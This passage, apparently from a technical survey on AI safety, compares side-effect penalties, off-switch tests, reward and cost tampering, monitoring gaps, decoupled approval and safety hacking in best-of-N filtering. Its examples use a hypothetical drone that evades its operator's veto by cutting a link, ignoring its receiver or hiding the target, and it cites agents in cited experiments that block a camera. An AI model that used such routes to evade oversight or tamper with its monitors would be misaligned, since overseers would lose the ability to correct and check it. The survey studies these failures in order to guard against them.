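### Choosing a baseline

| Baseline | The agent's world compared with | Known fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Charges for changes that others make |
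| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Rewards the agent for undoing its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | No longer charges for damage already under way |

Krakovna and colleagues show the first fault with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. Relative reachability and a version of AUP both led the agent to take the sushi off the belt when they used the starting-state baseline, but not when they used either of the other two baselines.

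This fault matters a great deal for oversight. Suppose engineers are about to install a stricter veto system in the drone. The system will put some states out of the drone's reach, and a penalty with a starting-state baseline counts this loss against the drone. The drone can avoid the penalty by preventing the installation, which it might otherwise have had no reason to do.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn this into a formal test by removing the task reward and checking whether any policy scores better on the side-effect term than a default policy, such as doing nothing. If one does, the term gives the agent an incentive to interfere. Their method rewards an agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks. In its basic form, the agent took the sushi in every run. When they counted only tasks that would still have been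 possible if the agent had done nothing, the agent never took it. With a neural network estimating the values, this change reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per run. They prove that the change removes the incentive, but only in worlds without randomness, which excludes most worlds with human overseers.

The inaction baseline fails differently. In another level, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase continues to count as a deviation from that baseline. Agents often collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

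Stepwise inaction removes that incentive, but it can also remove the incentive to undo harm the agent has set in motion. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. A drone that switched off its receiver would similarly be penalized once and then have no reason to switch it back on.

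Some researchers recommend measuring side effects against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start of the run. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, examine a proposal to pair that baseline with a reward for every step on which the task stays done, so that an agent that has rescued a vase doesn't then break it to match the baseline. They object that the agent would keep receiving reward after finishing the task, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing would probably cause a crash.

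### The level with an off switch

Turner and colleagues tested AUP and several variants on five small gridworlds. The agent had up to 20 steps, and in four of the levels it earned 1 point for reaching a goal. A hidden score deducted 2 points for a side effect. In the Correction level, the run ends after two steps, too soon to reach the goal, unless the agent disables an off switch. The best outcome is therefore for the agent to leave the switch alone and earn nothing.

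| Agent | Box in a corner | Person in the way | Off switch | Vase on a belt | Pallet approaching a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
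| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

In the last level, the agent fails if it stops the pallet, because it is supposed to leave alone events already under way. The full version of AUP passed every level with 30 random auxiliary goals, none of which was about an off switch. Disabling the switch changes nearly every auxiliary value at once, because an agent that is off can't pursue any goal, and AUP penalizes this change even though it is a gain. Relative reachability and the losses-only variant of AUP don't penalize gains, so neither stops the agent from disabling the switch.

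The version without a model fails because it compares disabling the switch with doing nothing for one step and then pursuing each auxiliary goal as well as possible, which includes disabling the switch on the next step. Turner and colleagues work through a case where the only auxiliary goal is staying on. With their discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever has a value of 250, but the penalty for disabling the switch is only 1. The full version uses a perfect model of the level to compare disabling the switch and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout. An agent that does nothing throughout has been turned off by the end of those steps, so the penalty for disabling the switch is large.

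The simpler version left the switch alone only when the weight λ was above 1, and at those weights the agent never finished a run by reaching a goal in any level. The penalty for ending the run was then larger than the reward, so the agent presumably had nothing to gain from the switch either.

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test, with partly different results. With the inaction baseline, penalties on losses again failed and penalties on any change passed. But all the starting-state penalties passed too, including the starting-state version of AUP. They suggest this was because disabling the switch is irreversible. Their tuning may also have contributed. For each level they chose the weight that gave the best hidden score, which a real designer would not have, and a heavy enough penalty can make an agent too passive to touch the switch. The pattern disappeared in the off-switch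 gridworld of Leike and colleagues, where interruption leaves the agent stuck on its tile instead of ending the run. So the result depends on how the simulator represents shutdown.

The Correction level tests only a shutdown that is certain and two steps away. If the humans weren't going to use the switch for another hundred steps, the agent would still be on at the end of a short prediction whether or not it disabled the switch now, and if it left the switch alone, it could still disable it later. The penalty for disabling it now would therefore be close to zero. The level also can't show how much useful work an agent gives up by being correctable, because any agent that leaves the switch alone shuts down before it can do the task.

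### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests side effects in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns grow nearby, but they don't affect the reward. At the end of a run, the side-effect score compares the green cells with how they would have looked if the agent had done nothing.

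Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Heavy penalties made the agents stop working on their tasks. In worlds where some cells, called spawners, kept producing new life at random, the agents destroyed the spawners to keep new patterns from growing. The sushi problem therefore also occurs in an environment that wasn't designed to show it.

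In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They trained a neural network to compress images of the game into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary goal. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects that remained | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Slightly higher |
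| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with random growth | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green cells. The penalty couldn't have raised a perfect learner's reward, but the researchers think it may have guided an imperfect learner towards the task. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because in a second set of runs on the first task, just over half of the side effects remained, with 98% of the reward. AUP did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, which surprised the researchers, and at high weights the agent stopped moving. The researchers also evaluated the agents on the same levels used for training. SafeLife contains no overseer, so a low side-effect score there shows only that an agent disturbs few green cells.

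### Setting the weight automatically

Current AI agents still cause many side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 simulated office tasks and counted every change beyond what the user had authorised. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. This method also covers acts nobody listed, but someone has to state what the user authorised in each task.

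Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language models. Several weaker models act as overseers and score each action the agent could take. The penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a safe default action. The penalty's weight adjusts like the multiplier in constrained learning, except that it does so while the agent is in use. After each step it changes by η·(loss − α), where the loss measures any violation, α is the target rate and η is a step size. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss converges to α or below, provided the default action is always safe and the overseers' scores always distinguish it from the alternatives.

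The researchers tested the method on text adventure games with ethical choices, from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. In one game, an agent without a penalty committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned 54 points. With a target rate of 15%, the agent's rate was 12.7% and it earned 55.5 points. With a target of 5%, its rate was 6.2% and it earned 39.5 points. In a second game, a target of 10% cut the violation rate from 30% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward. The method also kept violations near the target in a coding test where the researchers had told an agent to misbehave.

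In a gridworld where the agent could harm animals, the adaptive agent did slightly more harm in total over two runs than an agent with fixed-weight AUP. It did less harm in summer, when there were many animals (61 against 88), but more in winter (55 against 19), though it also explored nearly twice as many cells in winter. The adaptive agent was working towards a target rate of violations, so it had no incentive to go below that rate.

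The adaptive weight makes a list necessary again, because something must count the violations. In the games, a language model counted them using 13 categories, including deception and spying. If an agent could stop the model from detecting violations, every step would register as safe and the weight would fall by η·α, which is 0.005 per step with the settings for the 5% target. The highest weight in the first game averaged 0.82, so the penalty could fall to zero in under 200 steps. Overman and Bayati say that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

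### Charging only for harm the agent caused

Research on counterfactual harm compares what happened to someone with what would have happened to the same person otherwise. The idea has a long history in philosophy, on which *Counterfactual harm* (2022) draws. A simple version is

harm = max(0, outcome under the default action − outcome under the chosen action)

Suppose a treatment raises the health of 70 patients by one point and lowers the health of 30 others by the same amount. The average rises by 0.4, so the treatment satisfies a constraint on the average even though it harms 30% of the patients. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures both how often such harm occurs and how large it is. Its method estimates the harm in each recorded case, subtracts a penalty from the outcome and then trains a policy on the adjusted data. In simulations, this reduced harm while keeping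 outcomes relatively good.

For the drone, this would solve a problem with constraints that count every lost connection. If a storm brought down the communication tower, the drone would receive no penalty, because the tower would have fallen anyway. It would receive a penalty if it destroyed the tower itself. A strict rule would no longer keep the drone on the ground just because radio links sometimes fail.

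Choosing the outcome is difficult. If it is human welfare, the drone causes no harm by ignoring its receiver when the operator would have approved the mission or when the operator's veto would have been a mistake. The designer could instead measure whether a stop order would have worked, but that is close to Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, and it requires the designer to name the thing to protect. The comparison also has to come from a model, because nobody observes both versions of the same mission.

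### A lost veto can be a small change

Lindner and colleagues give an example of how a change's size can differ from its importance. An AI system runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty based on the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and changing the penalty's weight will not correct that.

Oversight has the same problem. Suppose the drone's designer picks 100 auxiliary goals, and the penalty is a weight multiplied by the share of those goals that an act affects. Destroying the missile site affects 10 goals, harming the operator affects 30, destroying the tower affects 20, and ignoring the receiver affects 1. Pointing the camera away from the target affects none. An obedient drone carries out half of its strikes, so its average penalty is half the penalty for destroying the site.

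| Weight | Obey | Harm the operator | Destroy the tower | Ignore the receiver | Hide the target | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | Harm the operator |
| 10 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 5.9 | 5 | Ignore the receiver |
| 50 | 2.5 | −11 | −7 | 1.5 | 1 | Obey |
| 150 | −2.5 | −51 | −37 | −9.5 | −9 | Stay at base (0) |

At a weight of 10, the penalty deters the two most destructive acts, even though nobody listed them. But the drone then switches to the least conspicuous way of escaping the veto. At a weight of 50, it obeys the veto and still makes every strike the operator approves.

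But the drone obeys at that weight because the penalty has halved the net value of a strike, from 10 points to 5, so escaping the veto is no longer worth the effort. Ignoring the receiver adds only half a point to the penalty, which is too little to explain the change. If a strike earned 40 points, the drone would go back to ignoring its receiver, for 31.5 points against 17.5 for obeying.

The designer would also have to find the right weight without knowing these numbers. Lindner and colleagues warn that the usual method, starting with a heavy penalty and gradually reducing it, can go straight from an agent that does nothing to an unsafe one. In this example, reducing the weight from 150 to 15 would have that effect.

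Part of the problem is that AUP and the future-task method preserve the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. A drone that ignores its receiver takes an option away from the operator but loses almost nothing itself. Some later methods also drop the part of AUP that made it pass the off-switch level. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative changes.

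A designer can add "a stop order would work" to the auxiliary goals, as Nayebi allows. As one goal among 101, it would add about a tenth of a point to the penalty for ignoring the receiver at a weight of 10, so it needs a much larger separate weight. With 40-point strikes and a general weight of 50, it would have to add about 14 points to the penalty. The designer would again be naming what to protect, but this one goal would cover the tower, the receiver and every other way of breaking the link. Like the obedience condition, it would not cover hiding the target.

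## What happens when the cost is measured or learned imperfectly?

A constrained-learning algorithm represents harm as a number, the cost, and the calculations so far have mostly assumed that this number is right. In practice it comes from a sensor, a person or a learned model, any of which can be wrong. Oversight poses a further problem, because the cost may reach the agent through the same channel that the constraint protects.

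### When cutting the link hides the cost

Suppose Hamilton's imaginary drone keeps learning while it is in use, and its operator reports violations over the radio link that also carries vetoes. If no report arrives, the drone's software records a cost of zero. Then

measured cost = true cost × [link works]

where the bracket is 1 if the link works and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the constraint is a rule against flying over villages instead of a rule about vetoes. Flying over a village on the way to the target earns 10 points, and going round it earns 6. Cutting the link takes 2 points of effort.

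| What the drone does | Points | True cost | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes round the village | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Flies over the village | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Cuts the link, then flies over the village | 8 | 1 | 0 |

With a budget of zero, the best policy is to cut the link and fly over the village. Without the constraint, the drone would still fly over the village, but it wouldn't cut the link, because cutting it would only lose 2 points. So the constraint gives the drone a reason to interfere with oversight that it wouldn't otherwise have.

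A small positive budget doesn't help. With a budget of 0.1, the drone flies over the village on every mission, cuts the link on 90% of them, and averages 8.2 points. The measured cost averages exactly 0.1, while the true cost is 1 on every mission. If the drone couldn't cut the link, the multiplier would settle at 4, the difference in points between the two routes. The drone gains by cutting the link whenever that multiplier, times the cost it would hide, exceeds the effort of cutting. The more points a rule takes away from the drone, the stronger its incentive to stop violations from being reported.

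The same thing happens when the constraint is about oversight itself. Harming the operator, destroying the tower and ignoring the receiver each prevent the act itself from being reported. Even if the cost function correctly listed all three, the measured cost of each would be zero, and a drone with a cost budget of zero would harm the operator to earn 9 points.

Camera Dropbox, a small simulated world from *MONA* (2025), has a similar structure. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It can instead block the camera with a box, which switches off the monitoring penalty and lets it score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the project's released data that an ordinary agent ended up cheating this way 91.5% of the time and behaving as intended 7.7%. The world is a grid of 16 cells and uses a penalty instead of a budget. The second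 score also gave the agent a reason to block the camera apart from the penalty, so we can't say how much of the cheating came from each.

*MONA* trains the agent on an overseer's approval of each action and stops it from planning far ahead, leaving the overseer to consider long-term consequences. When the approval was exact, cheating fell to zero and the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With very noisy approval, agents cheated more than with no approval, although without approval they needed to plan further ahead to learn the task. Heath replaced the exact approval with two learned models, one predicting intended behaviour and one predicting cheating. The best run had no cheating, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to cheat.

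Ordinary measurement noise is a milder problem than a cost the agent can switch off. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a policy for a small grid with unreliable observations that had an expected cost of 0.684, just under the limit of 0.692. Its expected reward was 3.426, about 18% below the 4.162 of the best policy with full observations, because the agent kept closer to the edge of the grid when it might be in danger. This caution works because the errors don't become more common when the agent breaks a rule.

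### Treating silence as unknown

The obvious fix is to stop counting a missing report as zero. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can't always observe their rewards. In its framework, the environment produces a reward at every step, and a separate monitor either passes it on to the agent or returns a symbol meaning "unobserved". If a human supervisor leaves the room, for example, the agent stops observing rewards, but its task stays the same.

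A drone built on this principle could learn from reported missions that flying over the village has a cost of 1. It would still count that cost when the link was down, so it would gain nothing by cutting the link.

Some acts may never produce a report. The algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues tries to observe every outcome it can, then assumes the worst about the rest. In their illustration, an agent can go up to some gold, right to a snake, or left to something it will never see. Going left might lead to a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent rules it out. The equivalent for a cost is to assume the maximum for any act that always prevents a report, such as destroying the tower. This is less restrictive than grounding the drone whenever a storm might interrupt the link, because the agent can still learn the cost of ordinary flying from missions with a working link. But the assumption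 would also forbid some harmless acts, such as flying through a tunnel that always blocks the signal.

The method assumes the monitor is truthful, meaning it reports the real value or nothing. The theory therefore doesn't cover a drone that could forge an "all clear." Kazemipour and colleagues also work with rewards instead of budgets, so a guarantee that the agent stays within a budget under these conditions would need its own proof.

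The framework also does not automatically make an agent value being monitored. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to turn monitoring on or off. While monitoring is on, the agent observes its rewards but incurs a penalty. Once it has learned what the rewards are, it will usually do best by leaving monitoring off. A designer who cares about oversight would have to penalize turning monitoring off instead, and measure that penalty by some means other than the monitoring itself.

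### What research on reward tampering adds

Researchers have long studied agents that corrupt their own rewards. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, formalised the problem of an agent that prefers states where a sensor error gives it a high reward. They found that standard methods do badly even under strong simplifying assumptions. Richer data can sometimes solve the problem, and making the agent's choices more random can reduce it.

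*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between changing the function that computes the reward and changing the information that the function receives. In one of the paper's gridworlds, an agent earns reward for each diamond it can see in a goal area. It can also visit a tile that adds a fake diamond to its view. The policy that earns the most reward is to fill the agent's whole view with fake diamonds and then go to the goal area.

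An agent can tamper with a cost, as with a reward, by changing either the function or the information the function receives. A drone could rewrite its cost formula, for example, or cut the link that supplies the formula's inputs. Tampering with a cost takes less skill, though. To raise its reward, an agent has to produce a particular false reading, since a dead sensor will usually give it nothing, but it can lower its measured cost just by breaking the sensor or the link.

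Everitt and colleagues discuss protecting the reward function by designing agents that judge every plan by their current one. A drone designed this way wouldn't benefit from rewriting its cost formula, because it would score the resulting missions with the old one. But it might have an incentive to stop its designers from correcting the formula. A version that ignores how changes to the formula will affect its later actions has no such incentive, for much the same reason that Q-learning can ignore interruptions. Neither version helps when the link is cut, because an intact formula still returns zero when no report arrives.

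For that problem, they suggest computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. A drone that knows it has just flown over a village would then incur the cost whether or not anyone reported the flight. The designer needs a function that reads those beliefs correctly, and the drone's observations must sometimes reveal the truth. If the function misreads some beliefs, the agent may learn to form those beliefs. It is hard to see how one would build a function that reads beliefs correctly from a large neural network whose internal representations nobody fully understands.

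Their analysis also suggests computing the reward from sensors whose information the agent itself needs, since the agent then has some reason to keep them accurate. The drone's receiver also supplies navigation data, which may be why ignoring it takes 3 points of effort. A separate sensor that only reports violations is of no use to the drone, so the drone loses little by breaking it. Everitt and colleagues expect that isolating or encrypting the reward process will eventually fail against a capable enough agent.

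### Putting a price on tampering

Penalizing the act of tampering can work very well if the penalty is reliable. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three internal "needs" that grew over time, and they earned reward for relieving them, for example by seeing something new or picking up the key. In some runs, one extra action reset all the needs to zero.

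With the reset action available, 2 of 80 training runs solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet doing the task was worth more than tampering. Relieving needs could never be worth more than 0.75 per episode, and every layout Metoyer checked had a route to the goal worth more than that. An agent acting at random would use the reset on 14% of steps. The trained agents used it less than that when needs grew slowly (6% to 10%) and more when needs grew faster (19% to 27%), but in both cases their choices stayed close to random overall. Letting an agent reset a signal may therefore ruin training even when the best policy would still do the task.

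Metoyer then subtracted a fixed price from the reward for each reset.

| Price per reset | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

With a penalty of 0.1 for tampering, all the agents solved the task, though more slowly than agents without the reset. Seven still used the reset at least once per episode on average. Metoyer had predicted before the experiment that the agents would keep tampering and fail the task.

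This is encouraging, but the simulator registered every reset, and the agent had no way to hide one or to get the same result by other means. The simulator for Osei's cleaning robot likewise recorded both exploits that the cost covered. For the drone, the record of a lost link would have to come from somewhere other than the link, such as a ground station that logs when contact drops. The designer could then apply the cost after landing, but the log wouldn't show whether the drone or a storm was responsible.

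### Asking about acts the agent didn't take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) separate the action the agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

Suppose a supervisor gives feedback of 1 for collecting apples and 0 for pressing a button, but pressing the button adds 10 to the next feedback the agent receives. An agent that receives feedback on its own actions gets 1 for apples and 10 for the button, so it learns to press the button. The table shows what happens when the agent chooses the action it asks about separately from the action it takes.

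| What the agent does | Answer about apples | Answer about the button |
|---|---|---|
| Collects apples | 1 | 0 |
| Presses the button | 11 | 10 |

Apples score one point higher in both rows. The extra 10 points are equally likely to be added to either question, so on average they give no advantage to pressing the button. Uesato and colleagues prove this for tampering that adds the same amount to the feedback for every possible question.

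The idea was tested in a three-dimensional world that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent can corrupt this feedback by pushing the blocks. Its real task is to collect apples, including a large one behind a locked door.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of own acts, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
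| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of own acts, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, safe from tampering | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that agents sometimes disturb the blocks by accident, so 6% is about as low as one could expect. Much of the improvement came from using approval at all. An agent that optimizes only the next piece of feedback won't seek out the blocks, although it will tamper with them if it passes them. These results are averages over only two training runs per method. The approval also came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, whereas a human supervisor would be less accurate and would have to judge acts that never happened.

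The proof doesn't cover cutting a link, because that replaces the feedback instead of adding to it. Uesato and colleagues point out that if the feedback is always overwritten with a constant, the agent can learn nothing. If the drone cuts the link only on a fraction p of steps and the link recovers each time, the answers carry no information on those steps and are correct on the others, so with the policy-gradient method the average update is (1 − p) times the correct one. The drone learns more slowly but in the right direction, and nothing rewards it for cutting the link. If the link never comes back, learning stops and the drone keeps the policy it had.

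This method preserves only the ranking of acts, which is the bigger obstacle to using it with a budget. Suppose tampering lowers every reported cost by 0.5. The drone can still tell which acts are worse, but a policy with a true cost of 0.6 appears to meet a budget of 0.1. A constrained learner also needs the absolute level of cost, perhaps from occasional inspections that don't depend on the link.

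Uesato and colleagues also describe tampering that specifically raises the feedback given when the operator is asked about that tampering. For example, the drone might send its operator a persuasive explanation of why the camera should point away from the target. The operator would then approve of hiding the target whenever asked, and asking separately wouldn't correct for that.

### Safety hacking

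Many harms cannot be measured directly, so designers train a model to recognise them. Any harmful behaviour that the model misses then satisfies the constraint. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses the consequences in a common procedure for language models. The procedure generates N answers, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest score from a learned reward model.

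Safety hacking occurs when the system returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter. It happens in two stages. First, the filter admits a few unsafe answers (contamination). Then the search for the highest score selects those answers more often than chance would (amplification).

Whether amplification occurs depends on the very top of the score range. For any score t, let A(t) be the probability that a random answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let B(t) be the same probability for unsafe answers. Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of safety hacking approaches 1 if one can raise the threshold t as N grows so that

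N·A(t) → 0 and N·B(t) → ∞

In a large enough batch, the highest-scoring answers include many unsafe ones and almost no safe ones. In the simplest case, 1% of all generated answers are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. The system then fails whenever a batch of N answers contains at least one of them, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. That is 1% for a single answer, about 63% for N = 100 and about 99% for N = 500.

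A more accurate filter delays this but doesn't necessarily prevent it. If one answer in 1,000 is of this kind, about 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of failure. However small the filter's average error is, the search will still find the exceptions if they score highest.

The drone could meet this condition easily. Suppose its planning software generates N flight plans, removes those that a learned filter classes as interference, and picks the one with the most expected points. Suppose also that 1% of the plans hide the target from the operator in a way the filter misses. Each of these plans has an expected score of 6 points, compared with 5 for a plan that obeys the veto. When N is 100, the probability that the software picks a plan that hides the target is again 63%. The software favors the unsafe plans because avoiding a veto earns points, so it is unwise to rely on an almost perfect filter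 to protect oversight.

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. Of all the answers, 39% were safe and passed the filter, while 1% were unsafe but passed. The unsafe answers were worse on average, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large, so a few received very high scores. As the number of samples increased from one to 8,192, the rate of safety hacking rose from 0.023 to 0.9996 and the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among answers that passed the filter kept the rate of safety hacking near its starting level.

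They then used a language model to generate 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts, and a separate classifier to decide which answers were really unsafe.

| Reward model | Unsafe with 1 sample | Unsafe with 256 samples | Of which, an unsafe answer beat a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 5.3% |

The answers and the filter's decisions were identical in both rows, so only the ranking differed. More search made the system less safe with Beaver but safer with Skywork, because Skywork tended to give its highest scores to safe answers. The decline in safety therefore depends on the combination of filter and reward model, and even with Beaver it was much smaller than in the artificial example. The reversal with Skywork might not hold for larger batches, since the order of the highest-scoring answers could still change.

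One way to limit amplification is to keep the final choice close to a random draw from the answers that passed. Wachi and colleagues prove that, for such methods, safety hacking has an upper bound that doesn't grow with N. These methods can't remove unsafe answers already in the feasible set, though, and with Skywork their cautious method did slightly worse than taking the highest score (8.7% against 6.8%).

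The theory covers independent samples from a fixed model that pass through the filter once. It doesn't establish anything definite about agents trained against a learned cost, or about planners that use each result to decide what to try next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such feedback could amplify errors more strongly, which seems plausible, but they didn't test it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that when a learned detector sets penalties during training, errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random errors at similar accuracy.

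### Learning the constraint from people

A designer who can't write down the constraint may be able to infer it from how people behave. If an expert consistently takes a longer route when a shorter one looks better, a constraint probably rules out the shorter one. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) is an early example of this approach.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely applicable version by Kim and colleagues. This version alternates between training an agent under the current constraint and revising the constraint to penalise whatever the agent does that the experts don't. For the drone, this would automate the trainers' manual patching, because whenever an agent found a new way to escape the veto that human pilots never used, the method would forbid it.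 Nobody would need to think of these acts in advance, and the whole process could run in simulation.

That is an advantage over a fixed list, but only for substitutes that the simulation allows and the learner discovers. If a more capable drone later finds an act that neither the experts nor the earlier agents tried, the learned cost of that act is a guess.

The demonstrations can also have several explanations. A pilot who never flies behind a mountain may be protecting the radio link, saving fuel or avoiding turbulence. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) calls the problem of inferring constraints from demonstrations ill-posed, which leads to inaccurate constraints. Its method tries to separate the task's goals from its constraints, and in new simulated situations it achieved up to 72% higher task success than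 the next best approach.

Even perfect inference can recover a different rule from the intended one. Qadri and colleagues use the example of an expert driving through a forest. They prove that inference recovers the region containing every position and speed from which that driver could no longer avoid a tree, rather than just the locations of the trees. This region depends on the vehicle, so a constraint learned from a car with good brakes is too lax for one with poor brakes.

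The same could happen with the drone's radio link. Suppose flying into a valley cuts off contact after four seconds, and the pilots' aircraft can turn round in three. Their demonstrations will include short trips into the valley, so the learned constraint will allow them. A heavier drone could make the same trips without violating the constraint, but it would lose contact if it took five seconds to turn.

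A constraint learned with one agent can work for another when the same rule applies to both. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares such rules to a speed limit. It reports that constraints learned with a simulated four-legged robot also worked for a simple point-shaped robot and for a four-legged robot with two legs disabled, and that both achieved expert-level performance. A ban on entering a certain area is easier to transfer than a rule about keeping an operator informed, because the latter depends on how each agent can affect what the operator sees.

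People can also supply the constraint by stating preferences. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats both the cost function and the budget d as unknown and learns them together, so the designer doesn't have to choose d. But a mistake in either one changes which policies are feasible. Singha (2026) notes in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that CPO assumes its constraints are correctly specified.

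Singha's method gives less weight to a learned reward when several value estimates disagree or when human raters do. A designer could treat learned costs similarly, assuming a higher cost wherever the raters disagreed. This assumes that errors are largest where disagreement is largest, which is often reasonable. It would fail if a drone pointed its camera away from the village, because every rater would see the same empty field and agree that nothing was wrong.

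## What do language models do when one route is penalised or blocked?

No sensor can detect that a sentence is harmful, so constrained learning for language models depends on learned costs. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and that network's score becomes the reward. This single score has to cover everything people value in an answer, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out that it may not be enough when aims such as helpfulness and harmlessness compete.

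### Safe RLHF and its successors

Dai and colleagues separated the two aims in *Safe RLHF* (2023). A reward model learns from people's judgments of how helpful answers are, and a cost model learns from their judgments of how harmful they are. Writing x for the prompt and y for the answer, the problem is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

The policy here is the language model, each action is the next fragment of text, and both scores arrive only when the answer is complete. As in other multiplier methods, the algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating λ, here using a moving average of the cost. At any given λ, the model trains on

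(r − λ·c) / (1 + λ)

Suppose a dangerous question has three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe general advice | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

Once λ passes 0.5, the safe advice scores best, as the designers intend. Training also pulls the model towards its original version. Dai and colleagues split this pull evenly between the reward and the cost, then divide by 1 + λ to keep the pull equally strong however large λ gets.

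As with the drone's unlisted acts, though, no λ can deter an answer whose harm the cost model misses. (Safety hacking depends on the same kind of error.)

*BeaverTails* (2023) applies the method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Helpfulness scores had no significant correlation with whether an answer was labelled safe, which is a good reason to learn separate scores for helpfulness and safety. But the paper compares costs before and after training using a cost model from earlier training, so the comparison can't detect harm that the cost model misses.

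Several later methods keep the basic design. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) provides a dataset of human safety preferences and trains with the same kind of multiplier, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier, so the designer has to choose a large enough penalty in advance, the difficulty that Ramirez and colleagues describe.

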